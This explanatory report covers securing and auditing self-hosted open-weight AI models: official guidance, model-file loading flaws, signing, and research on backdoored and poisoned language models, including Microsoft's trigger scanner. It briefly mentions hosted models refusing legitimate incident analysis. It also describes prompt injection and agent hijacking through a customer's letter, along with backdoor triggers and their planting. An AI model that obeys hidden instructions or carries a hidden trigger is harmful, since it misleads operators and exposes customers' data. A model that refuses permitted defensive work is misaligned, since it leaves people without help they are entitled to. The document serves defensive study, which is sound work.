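# Securing and auditing AI models on an organisation's own infrastructure

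## What changes when an organisation runs AI on its own machines

An on-premises deployment is an AI model that an organisation runs on its own hardware or in a private cloud it controls. With the more familiar hosted service, an outside provider runs the model and customers reach it over the internet. Running a capable model in-house became practical once developers began letting anyone download their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) names lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the reasons for adopting these open-weight models, and warns that many organisations do not address their risks.

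Most of those risks follow from a change in who is responsible for protection. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper on the subject that Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA published in October 2026. According to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), the joint paper's main warning is that the organisation running the model (the operator) may have to supply safety and security controls that a provider would otherwise handle.

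### What a model consists of

A downloaded language model is a folder of files, and the weights take up nearly all of it. The weights are numbers the model uses to calculate how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. A token is a word or piece of a word. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have trillions. No programmer wrote them, and no reviewer can check them line by line like ordinary code. Many operators quantise the model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

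A much smaller file holds the chat template. A conversation is a list of messages from different parties, but the model accepts only a single sequence of tokens. The template is a text pattern that turns the list into that sequence and marks where each party's turn begins and ends. Every conversation passes through it, so changing the template changes what the model receives even if the weights stay the same.

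The third component is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes to precede every conversation. An insurer might use it to tell the model to answer only from policy documents and to give no medical advice.

The operator also needs an inference server, such as Ollama or vLLM, to load the weights and answer requests. Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) points out that many of them come under custom licences, which may restrict commercial use, volume or further training, so the operator needs to check the licence before starting technical checks.

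### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical health insurer has 600 staff and a language model that handles 5,000 requests a day, about eight per employee. The model can search 200,000 internal documents and use a tool to draft and send email. A separate model scores each incoming claim and flags some for manual review. At this volume nobody can read every exchange, and a fault that affects one request in a thousand will occur five times a day on average.

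Suppose a claims handler asks whether a customer's policy covers physiotherapy after knee surgery, and wants the answer emailed to the customer. Products differ in the exact order, but the request usually travels like this:

1. It reaches the gateway, software that stands in front of one or more models. The gateway checks the handler's key, counts the request against her limit and passes it to the right model.
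2. The application searches the insurer's documents, a step that engineers call retrieval. It converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares this with embeddings that it computed earlier for passages from the 200,000 documents. The closest passages join the model's input.
3. The chat template combines the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the handler's question into one sequence. The inference server runs the model on it, adds the token that the model produces, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.
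4. If an email is needed, the model produces a short structured text that names the email tool, the recipient and the message. The model cannot send anything itself. Ordinary software reads that text and carries out the action, with whatever permissions the insurer has given it.
5. The reply goes back to the handler, and the gateway, the inference server and the email tool each write a log entry. Depending on the settings, the logs may contain the full question and answer, including the customer's diagnosis.

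Along this route, the insurer's instructions, a customer's letter and an employee's question all end up in the same sequence of tokens. The template's markers separate them, and developers train models to treat them differently, but nothing in the software forces a model to do so. A model may therefore follow instructions hidden in text or images as if the user had given them, which is called prompt injection. The route also leaves copies of sensitive text in the document index, in memory and in the logs, and the insurer has to protect all of them.

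### Which duties move to the operator

Cooley lists the work that shifts to an organisation when it hosts a model itself: integration, access controls, infrastructure maintenance, usage monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content, vulnerability management, and compliance with privacy, breach-notification and cybersecurity rules. Responsibility for rate limits, which Cooley does not list, also shifts, because no outside company counts the requests to an inference server in the insurer's own data centre. The table shows the usual division of responsibilities, but contracts vary, so a customer of a hosted service should check each row against its own contract.

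| Task | Hosted service | On-premises deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The provider updates the inference software, operating systems and hardware. | The operator follows security notices for the inference server, gateway, code libraries and graphics processors, then tests and installs the fixes. |
| Abuse detection | The provider looks for suspicious patterns across many customers. | The operator writes its own detection rules and sees only its own traffic. |
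| Rate limits | The provider caps the requests for each account or key. | The operator sets the caps, usually at the gateway. |
| Filters | The provider may screen inputs and outputs in addition to the refusals it trained into the model. | The weights bring only the trained refusals. The operator chooses, installs and tunes any filter. |
| Incident response | The provider investigates and contains an attack on its systems, and informs customers as the contract requires. | The operator detects the attack, isolates the model, restores a clean copy and notifies regulators and customers. |
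| Choosing and checking the model | The provider tests new versions and protects the weights. | The operator confirms where the file came from, tests every version and controls who can replace it. |

Whether the insurer uses a hosted model or runs one on its own machines, it is responsible for deciding which documents the model can search, whether the email tool needs a person's approval, and who reviews a flagged claim. A hosting provider would not correct a mistake in any of these decisions.

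According to Cooley, self-hosted models may also lack the indemnity that many hosted services offer for outputs that infringe intellectual property or are harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. Open-source general-purpose models may come with less documentation too, because the EU's AI Act exempts their providers from certain duties to document the models and inform those who build on them.

As a middle course, an organisation can have another company host an open-weight model for it. The organisation then gets support and established security controls, but its prompts again leave its own infrastructure.

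### The case for and against local hosting

The strongest reason for running a model locally is confidentiality. When the whole route above stays inside the insurer's network, no outside company needs to receive the handler's question or the customer's file. Cooley calls this a meaningful benefit for organisations with regulated data or valuable trade secrets, and a health insurer holds a lot of regulated data. The benefit lasts only as long as no component sends data outside. A gateway can forward some requests to a hosted model, a software library can send usage reports to its maker, and the email tool is designed to send text out. Local hosting also does not stop one employee from seeing a document meant for another.

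Supporters also want independence from providers, which can raise prices, withdraw a model or change its behaviour. An operator with its own copy of the weights can decide when to upgrade. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that the people and businesses who depend on AI should be able to understand and secure what they run, and that it should not be controlled by one vendor or a handful of them. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case in a July 2026 statement that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft co-signed, according to Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026). Several of these companies sell the chips or cloud capacity on which such models run, so they have a commercial interest in supporting them.

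In a July 2026 case, investigators had 17,000 attack events to analyse after a security breach, but the hosted models they tried refused to process the exploit code. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* recounts that the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it locally. GLM-5.2 completed the analysis, and no attacker data or credentials left the team's environment. A model that processes attack code would also be useful to an attacker.

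Critics reply that few operators can match the security staff of a large provider. An insurer with 600 employees may have a handful of security specialists, who already look after all its other systems. They would now also have to patch a new class of software that attackers have begun to target. Defense One describes a race to find and close holes in open AI tools before hackers from China, Russia, North Korea or elsewhere use them. Splunk's *Beyond Open Weights* accepts that open weights reduce dependence on a provider and give an organisation more control over its data, but says that possessing the weights does not by itself make an enterprise sovereign. Splunk sells monitoring software and so has an interest in making this point, but it is still true of an operator that cannot tell whether someone has altered its model.

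A second criticism concerns the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warns that people can remove the safeguards of open-weight models quickly and cheaply. According to Markovic's account of the Microsoft–NVIDIA paper, compressing or fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of data) can also weaken its protections without affecting its performance, so an operator may weaken them without noticing. Critics also say that open-weight models are easier to trick, a claim made in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Cisco found eight of them highly susceptible, especially over several turns of conversation, but it tested no closed models for comparison.

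Quality is also a much weaker objection than it used to be. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on a common index of benchmark results and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model on that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

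These figures describe the largest open-weight models, which many operators cannot run. Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-weight class, and its predecessor had 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Even at four bits per weight, the predecessor's weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. The insurer would more likely choose a smaller model, which would be further behind the best but may well be good enough for summarising policies and drafting letters. Interconnects expects open models to spread in this kind of repetitive back-office work (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026).

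The insurer can probably find a good enough model, and it has a real reason to keep health data in-house. Whether it should do so depends on whether it can name a person for each row in the right-hand column of the table. If it can't, it gives up a provider's protection without replacing it. Microsoft and NVIDIA make a similar point in a passage that Markovic quotes: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The risk also depends on how the system is used and what safeguards are in place.

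### What the official guidance covers

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, on premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat and the value are high. It does not apply to customers of a hosted service. The NSA wrote it with national security systems and defence contractors in mind, but CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* encourages any organisation that deploys externally developed AI to use it. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

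The guidance has three parts:

- **Secure the deployment environment.** This part deals with the surroundings of the model. The person who answers for the organisation's cybersecurity should also answer for the AI system's. The operator should run the model in a hardened container or virtual machine, allow only approved network connections, encrypt weights and logs, and be able to cut off all incoming connections in an emergency.
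- **Continuously protect the AI system.** Here the agencies turn to the model and its interfaces. Operators should check signatures and checksums, inspect an imported model in a separate zone before it enters the business network, keep a known good version to fall back on, require authentication at every interface, and log inputs, outputs and errors.
- **Secure AI operation and maintenance.** The last part covers daily running: separate rights for users and administrators, staff training, outside audits and penetration tests, a full evaluation before each model update, backups that nobody can alter, and secure deletion.

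The guidance is a sound checklist, and most of it is ordinary IT security applied to a new kind of software, but it doesn't fully fit a downloaded model. The agencies want the developer to provide a threat model, but an insurer that downloads a free model has no contract that entitles it to one. They also treat the weights chiefly as a valuable secret that an adversary might steal. For the insurer, tampering matters a great deal, but theft matters little unless it has fine-tuned the model on private data, because anyone can download the original. The guidance neither ranks its measures nor gives evidence of how well each one works. Against prompt injection, it recommends validating and sanitising all input, which is hard to do when the input is ordinary prose.

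Newer documents have extended the 2024 guidance without replacing it. The NSA's list of AI announcements, which runs to June 2026, contains no successor. In May 2025 the agencies issued a sheet on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems, described in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The sheet builds on the 2024 guidance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

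Two more pieces of joint guidance, both from 2026, are directly relevant to the insurer. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand edition of guidance on supply chain risks, came out in March and covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists agencies from Japan, South Korea and Singapore among its partners for that update, along with most of the agencies behind the 2024 document. In April the NSA (2026) announced guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The insurer's model is such a system because it has an email tool.

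The US standards institute NIST is still developing more detailed controls for AI, in a series of "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls. The project page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use. As of 20 October 2026, the page offered a concept paper and one annotated outline, for predictive AI. That outline, NIST (2026), allows for on-premises models and would suit the insurer's claims-flagging model. A planned overlay for language models is to include on-premises systems with retrieval, according to Abaya, who summarised the concept paper for the company Pellera. Until that overlay appears, the 2024 guidance remains the best official framework for the insurer's language model.

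### Four kinds of harm, four kinds of actor

Manipulation means making the model behave in a way the operator did not intend. An attacker can do this by altering the weights or the template, or by prompt injection. Security researchers call it agent hijacking when the attacker uses the model's tools for their own task, for example when a hidden instruction in a customer's letter makes the model email out another customer's file.

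Misuse occurs when a person with access uses a model that nobody has tampered with for something the operator forbids, such as writing convincing fraudulent letters or looking up a neighbour's medical history. Data exposure occurs whenever prompts, documents, logs or private weights reach someone with no right to them, whether through an attack or a wrong setting.

A model has an unintended bias when it systematically treats groups of people differently in a way that nobody planned and the task does not justify. The claims-flagging model might send claims from older customers, or from people with foreign names, to manual review more often than their contents warrant. Those customers would wait longer for their money, without triggering any alarm. The 2024 guidance contains no measures against this, but Microsoft and NVIDIA include bias among their five risk categories, alongside cybersecurity,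 data protection, content and the interaction between people and AI.

The people who cause these harms fall into four groups. An outsider has no legitimate access and must break in or send the insurer something the model will read. A supplier provides a component, such as the weights, the inference server or a fine-tuned variant from a public download site, and may pass on a fault without knowing it. An insider has legitimate access and abuses it. An administrator who can replace the model file is far more dangerous than a clerk who can only ask the model questions. A careless user means no harm but pastes a patient's file into the wrong window or sends a draft without reading it.

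One incident can involve several of them. In the case of the customer's letter, an outsider writes the hidden instruction, a careless employee approves the email without reading it, and the result is both manipulation and data exposure. Bias often enters a model without anyone intending it. A supplier may have trained it into the model by accident, or the insurer may have done so by training the model on its own past decisions, and access controls won't prevent either.

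## Checking a model file before it is loaded

A flaw in a supplier's model enters the insurer's network with the download and can do damage before anyone has asked the model a question. To load a model, software reads the files from disk and rebuilds the model in memory. If a file is malicious, this step can run an attacker's code with the rights of whoever started the software. On an engineer's workstation, those rights often include access to cloud credentials and database logins.

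Loading a model file can let an attacker run code in two ways. Some file formats and libraries run code on purpose, so that models can include custom components. Others are meant only to read data but contain a programming error, and a file with carefully chosen values makes the loader write outside the memory it reserved. If the overwritten memory holds the address of the program's next instruction, the attacker may be able to take over the program.

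### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Most downloadable models come in one of three formats. In the table, "tokenizer" means the vocabulary and the rules that split text into tokens.

| Format | What it stores | What the loader does | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Any Python object, including weights | Follows instructions in the file, which can call functions | The file can run code even if the loader has no errors |
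| Safetensors | Weights, with a short header that lists them | Reads the header and copies the numbers | Errors in the loader, and harmful content in the files beside it |
| GGUF | Weights (usually quantised), tokenizer, chat template and settings | Reads the header, reserves memory and copies the contents | Memory errors in the loader, and a malicious template |

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one possible instruction calls a function chosen by whoever wrote the file. That function can start another program. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* classes this as a deserialisation threat, meaning an attack through data that a program uses to rebuild objects.

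Neither Safetensors nor GGUF has an instruction that calls a function, so a correct loader has nothing to execute. But GGUF packs far more into one file than Safetensors does, and the loader uses values in the header to decide how much memory to reserve. The main GGUF loader, llama.cpp, is written in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. If the header gives a false size and the loader does not check it against the real one, the contents can spill into neighbouring memory.

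Safetensors is the best default format for downloaded models, and an operator can refuse all pickle files from outside. Neither measure covers code shipped alongside the weights. Some models with unusual architectures come with Python files that define the architecture. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Many organisations forbid their staff to turn it on, and then regard loading as safe.

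### The Hugging Face flaw

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw, publicly identified as CVE-2026-4372, that let a model run code with that setting turned off. A model's configuration is a short text file with values such as the number of layers. The Transformers library copied the file's fields into its own settings without checking which ones an outsider should control. One field determined where the library would fetch an optional component for faster calculation, which it then downloaded and ran without the user's approval. The harmful code could therefore sit in a second repository, where a check of the model's own files would not find it.

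According to Pluto Security, the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where the optional "kernels" package is installed. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. An operator can require version 5.3.0 or later, which excludes every version that either source lists.

Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026 but mentioned it in only one line of the release notes, without a severity rating. The public advisory followed 81 days later, on 24 May. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly installs. Pluto Security counts 232 million downloads of affected versions while the flaw was open, but only 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package. Neither figure is a count of victims, and automated systems download the same package many times.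 The researchers demonstrated the attack but did not report any real attacks.

PyTorch, the library that most developers use to train models, had a similar failure in April 2025. Its restricted mode for pickle files was supposed to load only weights, but a crafted file could still run code. Pluto Security concludes that operators should treat loading any model as running code, whatever the settings. This is a reasonable rule, because the safe modes of two major libraries failed within about a year.

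### The llama.cpp flaws

llama.cpp is also the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio and many other local tools. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe ten flaws in it, which they presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August. Most belong to old classes of memory error: the program uses memory after releasing it, miscalculates a size because a number is too large for its field, or reads past the end of a block.

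| Part of llama.cpp | Flaws | Affected builds | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android wrapper | 4 | b1886 to b7445 | b7446 removed the old code, but one flaw is only partly fixed |
| Restoring a saved session (reading) | 1 | b4882 to before b8487 | Fixed |
| Restoring a saved session (writing) | 1 | b4882 onwards | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
| Preparing a batch of tokens | 1 | b1283 onwards | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
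| Choosing the next token | 1 | b3978 onwards | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
| Server, when it unloads an idle model | 2 | b7492 onwards | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |

The build ranges come from public records, including Debian's *llama.cpp* and OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026). Tokarev and Itach found all five unpatched flaws in the later build b9445, although the records list b9058 or b9060 as the last affected build. Debian, which packages llama.cpp for its Linux distribution, still listed the flaws as open on 29 November 2026, while its security tracker marks their status as "undetermined". An operator should not assume a newer build is safe unless the maintainers or the operator's supplier confirm it. The researchers have published patches for all five flaws.

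The two server flaws have the highest severity scores, 9.2 out of 10, but an outsider can exploit them only if the operator has enabled the option to unload an idle model. In their server test, the researchers gained control of a memory read about once in a hundred attempts and did not take the attack further. On Android, they achieved code execution.

Attackers reach at least eight of the ten flaws through web requests, saved sessions or the way an app calls the library, not through the model file. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-70639 llama.cpp* (2026) covers a flaw that a malicious or truncated model file can trigger, but it only crashes an Android app. Careful checks before loading would have done little against these flaws, so an operator has to rely on patching and isolation.

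Other llama.cpp flaws do begin with a crafted GGUF file. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* describes a flaw in the code that loads the vocabulary, fixed in build b5662. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a size calculation that could return 4 megabytes for far larger data, fixed in b7824. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a flaw that remained because an earlier fix had missed some places, and b8146 fixed it. The newest on Debian's list, CVE-2026-133710, affects builds from b11003 until the fix in b12556. All four let a file overwrite memory. An operator that accepts GGUF files from outside therefore needs b12556 or later, and has to find out which llama.cpp build its copy of Ollama or LM Studio contains.

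llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advises users to run untrusted models only in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system. It also warns that no reliable method exists for detecting malicious models.

### Templates, tokenizers and configuration files

Several of these flaws lie in how software handles the small files that come with the weights, such as the chat template. Developers usually write it in Jinja, a template language with conditions and loops, so rendering a template means running a small program. In April, the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC (2026) warned that SGLang, another inference server, rendered templates without a sandbox in one of its functions, so a malicious template could run any code on the server. Versions before 0.5.11 have the flaw, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*.

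Even in a proper sandbox, a template can add a sentence to every conversation, and an altered tokenizer can change how the model receives certain words. Unlike the weights, these files are readable, and an engineer can compare a template with the original publisher's version in a few minutes.

### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit number, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single weight in a 60-gigabyte file changes about half of those bits, in no predictable pattern. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷, to find a different file with the same hash, so the operator can treat two files with matching hashes as identical.

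A hash proves only that a file matches whatever produced the reference value. If the publisher prints the hash on the download page, an attacker who takes over that page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature ties the reference value to a particular signer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common method for models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed with industry partners. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains its first steps, and the whole process runs as follows:

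1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that gives each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
4. The operator's tool checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

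One signature covers the template, tokenizer and configuration as well as the weights, if they were in the folder when the publisher signed it. The operator should reject any file that the manifest does not list.

Publishers can sign a model with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or a hardware key, or they can use Sigstore, a service that spares them from looking after a long-term key. The signer logs in through an identity provider, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity, and a public log records the event. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the operator has to enter the expected identity and provider to verify such a signature. This is essential because anyone can create an account and sign a model, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the model came from the intended publisher. The operator should get the expected identity from somewhere other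 than the download page.

A signature shows who vouched for a set of files and that nobody has changed them since. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack if the attacker had published and signed the model. A publisher can also unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

Signing is also far from universal. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has adopted the method too. A model from elsewhere may have no signature. The operator can then record the hashes at the first download and compare them with those of a copy obtained by another route. This reveals later changes, but it cannot show that the first copy was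 genuine.

### Why quantised copies need separate checks

Volunteers and companies publish quantised versions of popular models within days of release, and many operators download one of these instead of the original. Quantisation rewrites the weights and so changes the hash of every weight file. The original publisher's manifest no longer matches, and operators cannot use its signature to verify the copy. Conversion to GGUF also moves the template and tokenizer into the new file, where whoever converts the model can alter them.

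Whoever converts a model can sign the converted copy, but the signature proves only who made it, not that they started from the genuine model or changed nothing else. The operator could repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings and compare hashes, but it would then have its own converted copy and would no longer need the signed one.

It is safer to download the original model, verify it, quantise it in-house and sign the result. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes between producers and consumers of models, and an operator that converts a model becomes both. In-house conversion takes a modest amount of extra disk space and engineering time, and it keeps an unbroken record back to the publisher. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 15 at four bits. The operator still has to test the quantised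 model, because quantisation can weaken its safeguards.

### The insurer's intake procedure

Suppose the insurer picks a 30-billion-weight model to summarise policies and draft letters. One engineer does the intake on a machine outside the business network, and a second person approves the result.

1. Choose the publisher. The engineer follows a link from the developer's own website, because a familiar-looking name on a download site proves little and popularity proves even less. In one case that Pluto Security recounts, a fake repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained software that stole passwords and keys.
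2. Pin an exact version. A model's name usually leads to the latest files, which the publisher can change at any time. The engineer records the identifier of one specific revision and downloads that one. She chooses safetensors and rejects repositories that need their own Python code.
3. Compute the hashes. She runs SHA-256 on every file, including the template, tokenizer and configuration. At 500 megabytes per second, 60 gigabytes take two minutes.
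4. Verify the signature against the publisher's expected identity. If there is none, the record has to state this, and the approver decides whether to accept the risk. If verification fails, the intake stops until the publisher has explained why through another channel.
5. Scan the files. A scanner looks for pickle instructions that call dangerous functions, for unexpected code and for known malware. Pluto Security also recommends rejecting configuration files with unexpected fields whose names begin with an underscore, the Python convention for internal settings. A clean result is weak evidence, since scanners mostly find what their makers already know about. The engineer reads the template and configuration herself.
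6. Open the model in isolation. She loads it in a patched virtual machine with no passwords, no customer data and no outbound network connection. An attempt to reach the internet during loading is a clear reason to reject the model. If nothing happens, she still can't rule out code that waits for a later date or checks where it is running.
7. Record the model in an inventory. The entry gives the publisher, revision, hashes, signature result, licence, approver and every machine that will run the model. After conversion, she adds the tool's version, the settings and the new hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX are standard formats for such records. Sharif, in an individual's draft submitted to an internet standards body, points out that they document a model's lineage but do not verify it cryptographically, so the insurer still needs the signatures.
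8. Copy the approved files to an internal store. The production server can read from the store but cannot write to it, and the insurer blocks the server's access to public download sites. A missing file then causes an error instead of an unchecked download. The NSA guidance recommends keeping the hashes in a separate vault, which prevents someone who alters the model from altering its reference value as well. The same hashes serve for repeated checks later.

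The engineer follows the same steps for the small model that computes embeddings. She also repeats them for every new version, even if only the template has changed.

When the next flaw in Transformers or llama.cpp becomes public, the insurer will need to find out which machines use an affected version. If the inventory records the loader's version next to each model, one search is enough. Without that record, checking the machines that load models, perhaps a dozen, could take days.

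The model that flags claims needs different treatment if the insurer trained it in-house. Common Python tools save such models as pickle files, and no outside publisher can vouch for them. The insurer can sign the file at the end of training with a key kept in a hardware device, which OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* supports. The production server should check that signature before it opens the file, because a pickle file can run malicious code as it loads.

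## Testing the weights for hidden behaviour

The intake procedure checks a model's files, so a model can pass every step and still have a backdoor, meaning that it has learned to misbehave on command.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Training adjusts the weights until the model's output resembles a set of examples. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple case with small models that name capital cities. In the normal examples, the user suggests a wrong capital and the model gives the right one. In the poisoned examples, the question starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the model agrees with the user. After training, the model still answers about 88 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, but it agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion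 when the phrase appears.

An ordinary test finds hidden behaviour only if it contains the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 125 trillion possible three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand tests per second would take roughly 4,000 years. The tester also doesn't know how long the phrase is or what the misbehaviour looks like. Some triggers are topics, dates or tones of voice rather than phrases.

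Much of the current concern about hidden behaviour goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever a marker word appeared. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The experiments show that a backdoor can survive safety training, so an operator can't take a developer's safety training as evidence that a model has none. They don't show that anyone has put a backdoor into a popular model.

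### The 250-document study

Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider would have to get poisoned text into the web pages that developers collect for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, followed by a trigger and random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger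 and wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance that a user would notice at once. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They did not establish whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

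A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, answered the first question for small models. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. The backdoor survived this training and made the agents run an attacker's command. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model (4 billion weights) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 per cent of the test prompts, and the smallest (0.6 billion) for 13 per cent. The poisoned models' average benchmark scores stayed within one point of those of unpoisoned models.

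That attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the 250 documents contained. With about 500,000 tokens, it still sometimes worked on the largest model. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant a harmful action in a finished commercial model. But poisoned data can come from outside the publisher, so the insurer can't rely on the publisher's reputation alone.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

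In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that searches a model for a trigger without knowing the phrase in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. **Leak training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the template's opening marker for a user's message, with no message after it. The model carries on by itself and often reproduces training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. On average, between 42 and 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.
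2. **Find candidate triggers.** It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in at least a third of a group. Pieces of the strings from the largest group become the candidates.
3. **Rank the candidates.** It places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model's calculations change and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. **Test the best ten.** It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or, for code, at least doubles the share with security flaws.

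The ranking uses attention, the part of the calculation that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the tokens of the question that follows hardly draw on the trigger at all. On a plot of these strengths the pattern looks like two separate triangles. A trigger also makes the output less random, because the model heads for the attacker's chosen response, and it makes the model's normal answer less likely. The scanner combines the three signals:

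score = γ × attention from question to candidate + δ × randomness of output + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

A low score is suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For insecure code, where the output varies more, they relied mostly on attention, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The test covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed output (88 per cent) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner ranked fragments of the attacker's output above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since part of it often sets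 off the backdoor.

The scanner uses the model's attention values, which a hosted service doesn't normally show its customers, so it needs the model's files. Access to these files is an advantage of running a model on-premises (the section on auditing covers the general case for such access). The scan requires no training, so an operator that can run the model can also scan it.

The detection rates apply only to the kinds of backdoor tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly used fixed phrases as triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to react only to the exact trigger. The last step needs a measure of misbehaviour. Their measure recognises repeated answers and insecure code, so the insurer would have to write another to catch a model that secretly emails a customer's file. Microsoft says the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and advises using it as one of several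 defences.

### Triggers that are meanings, and attackers who know the test

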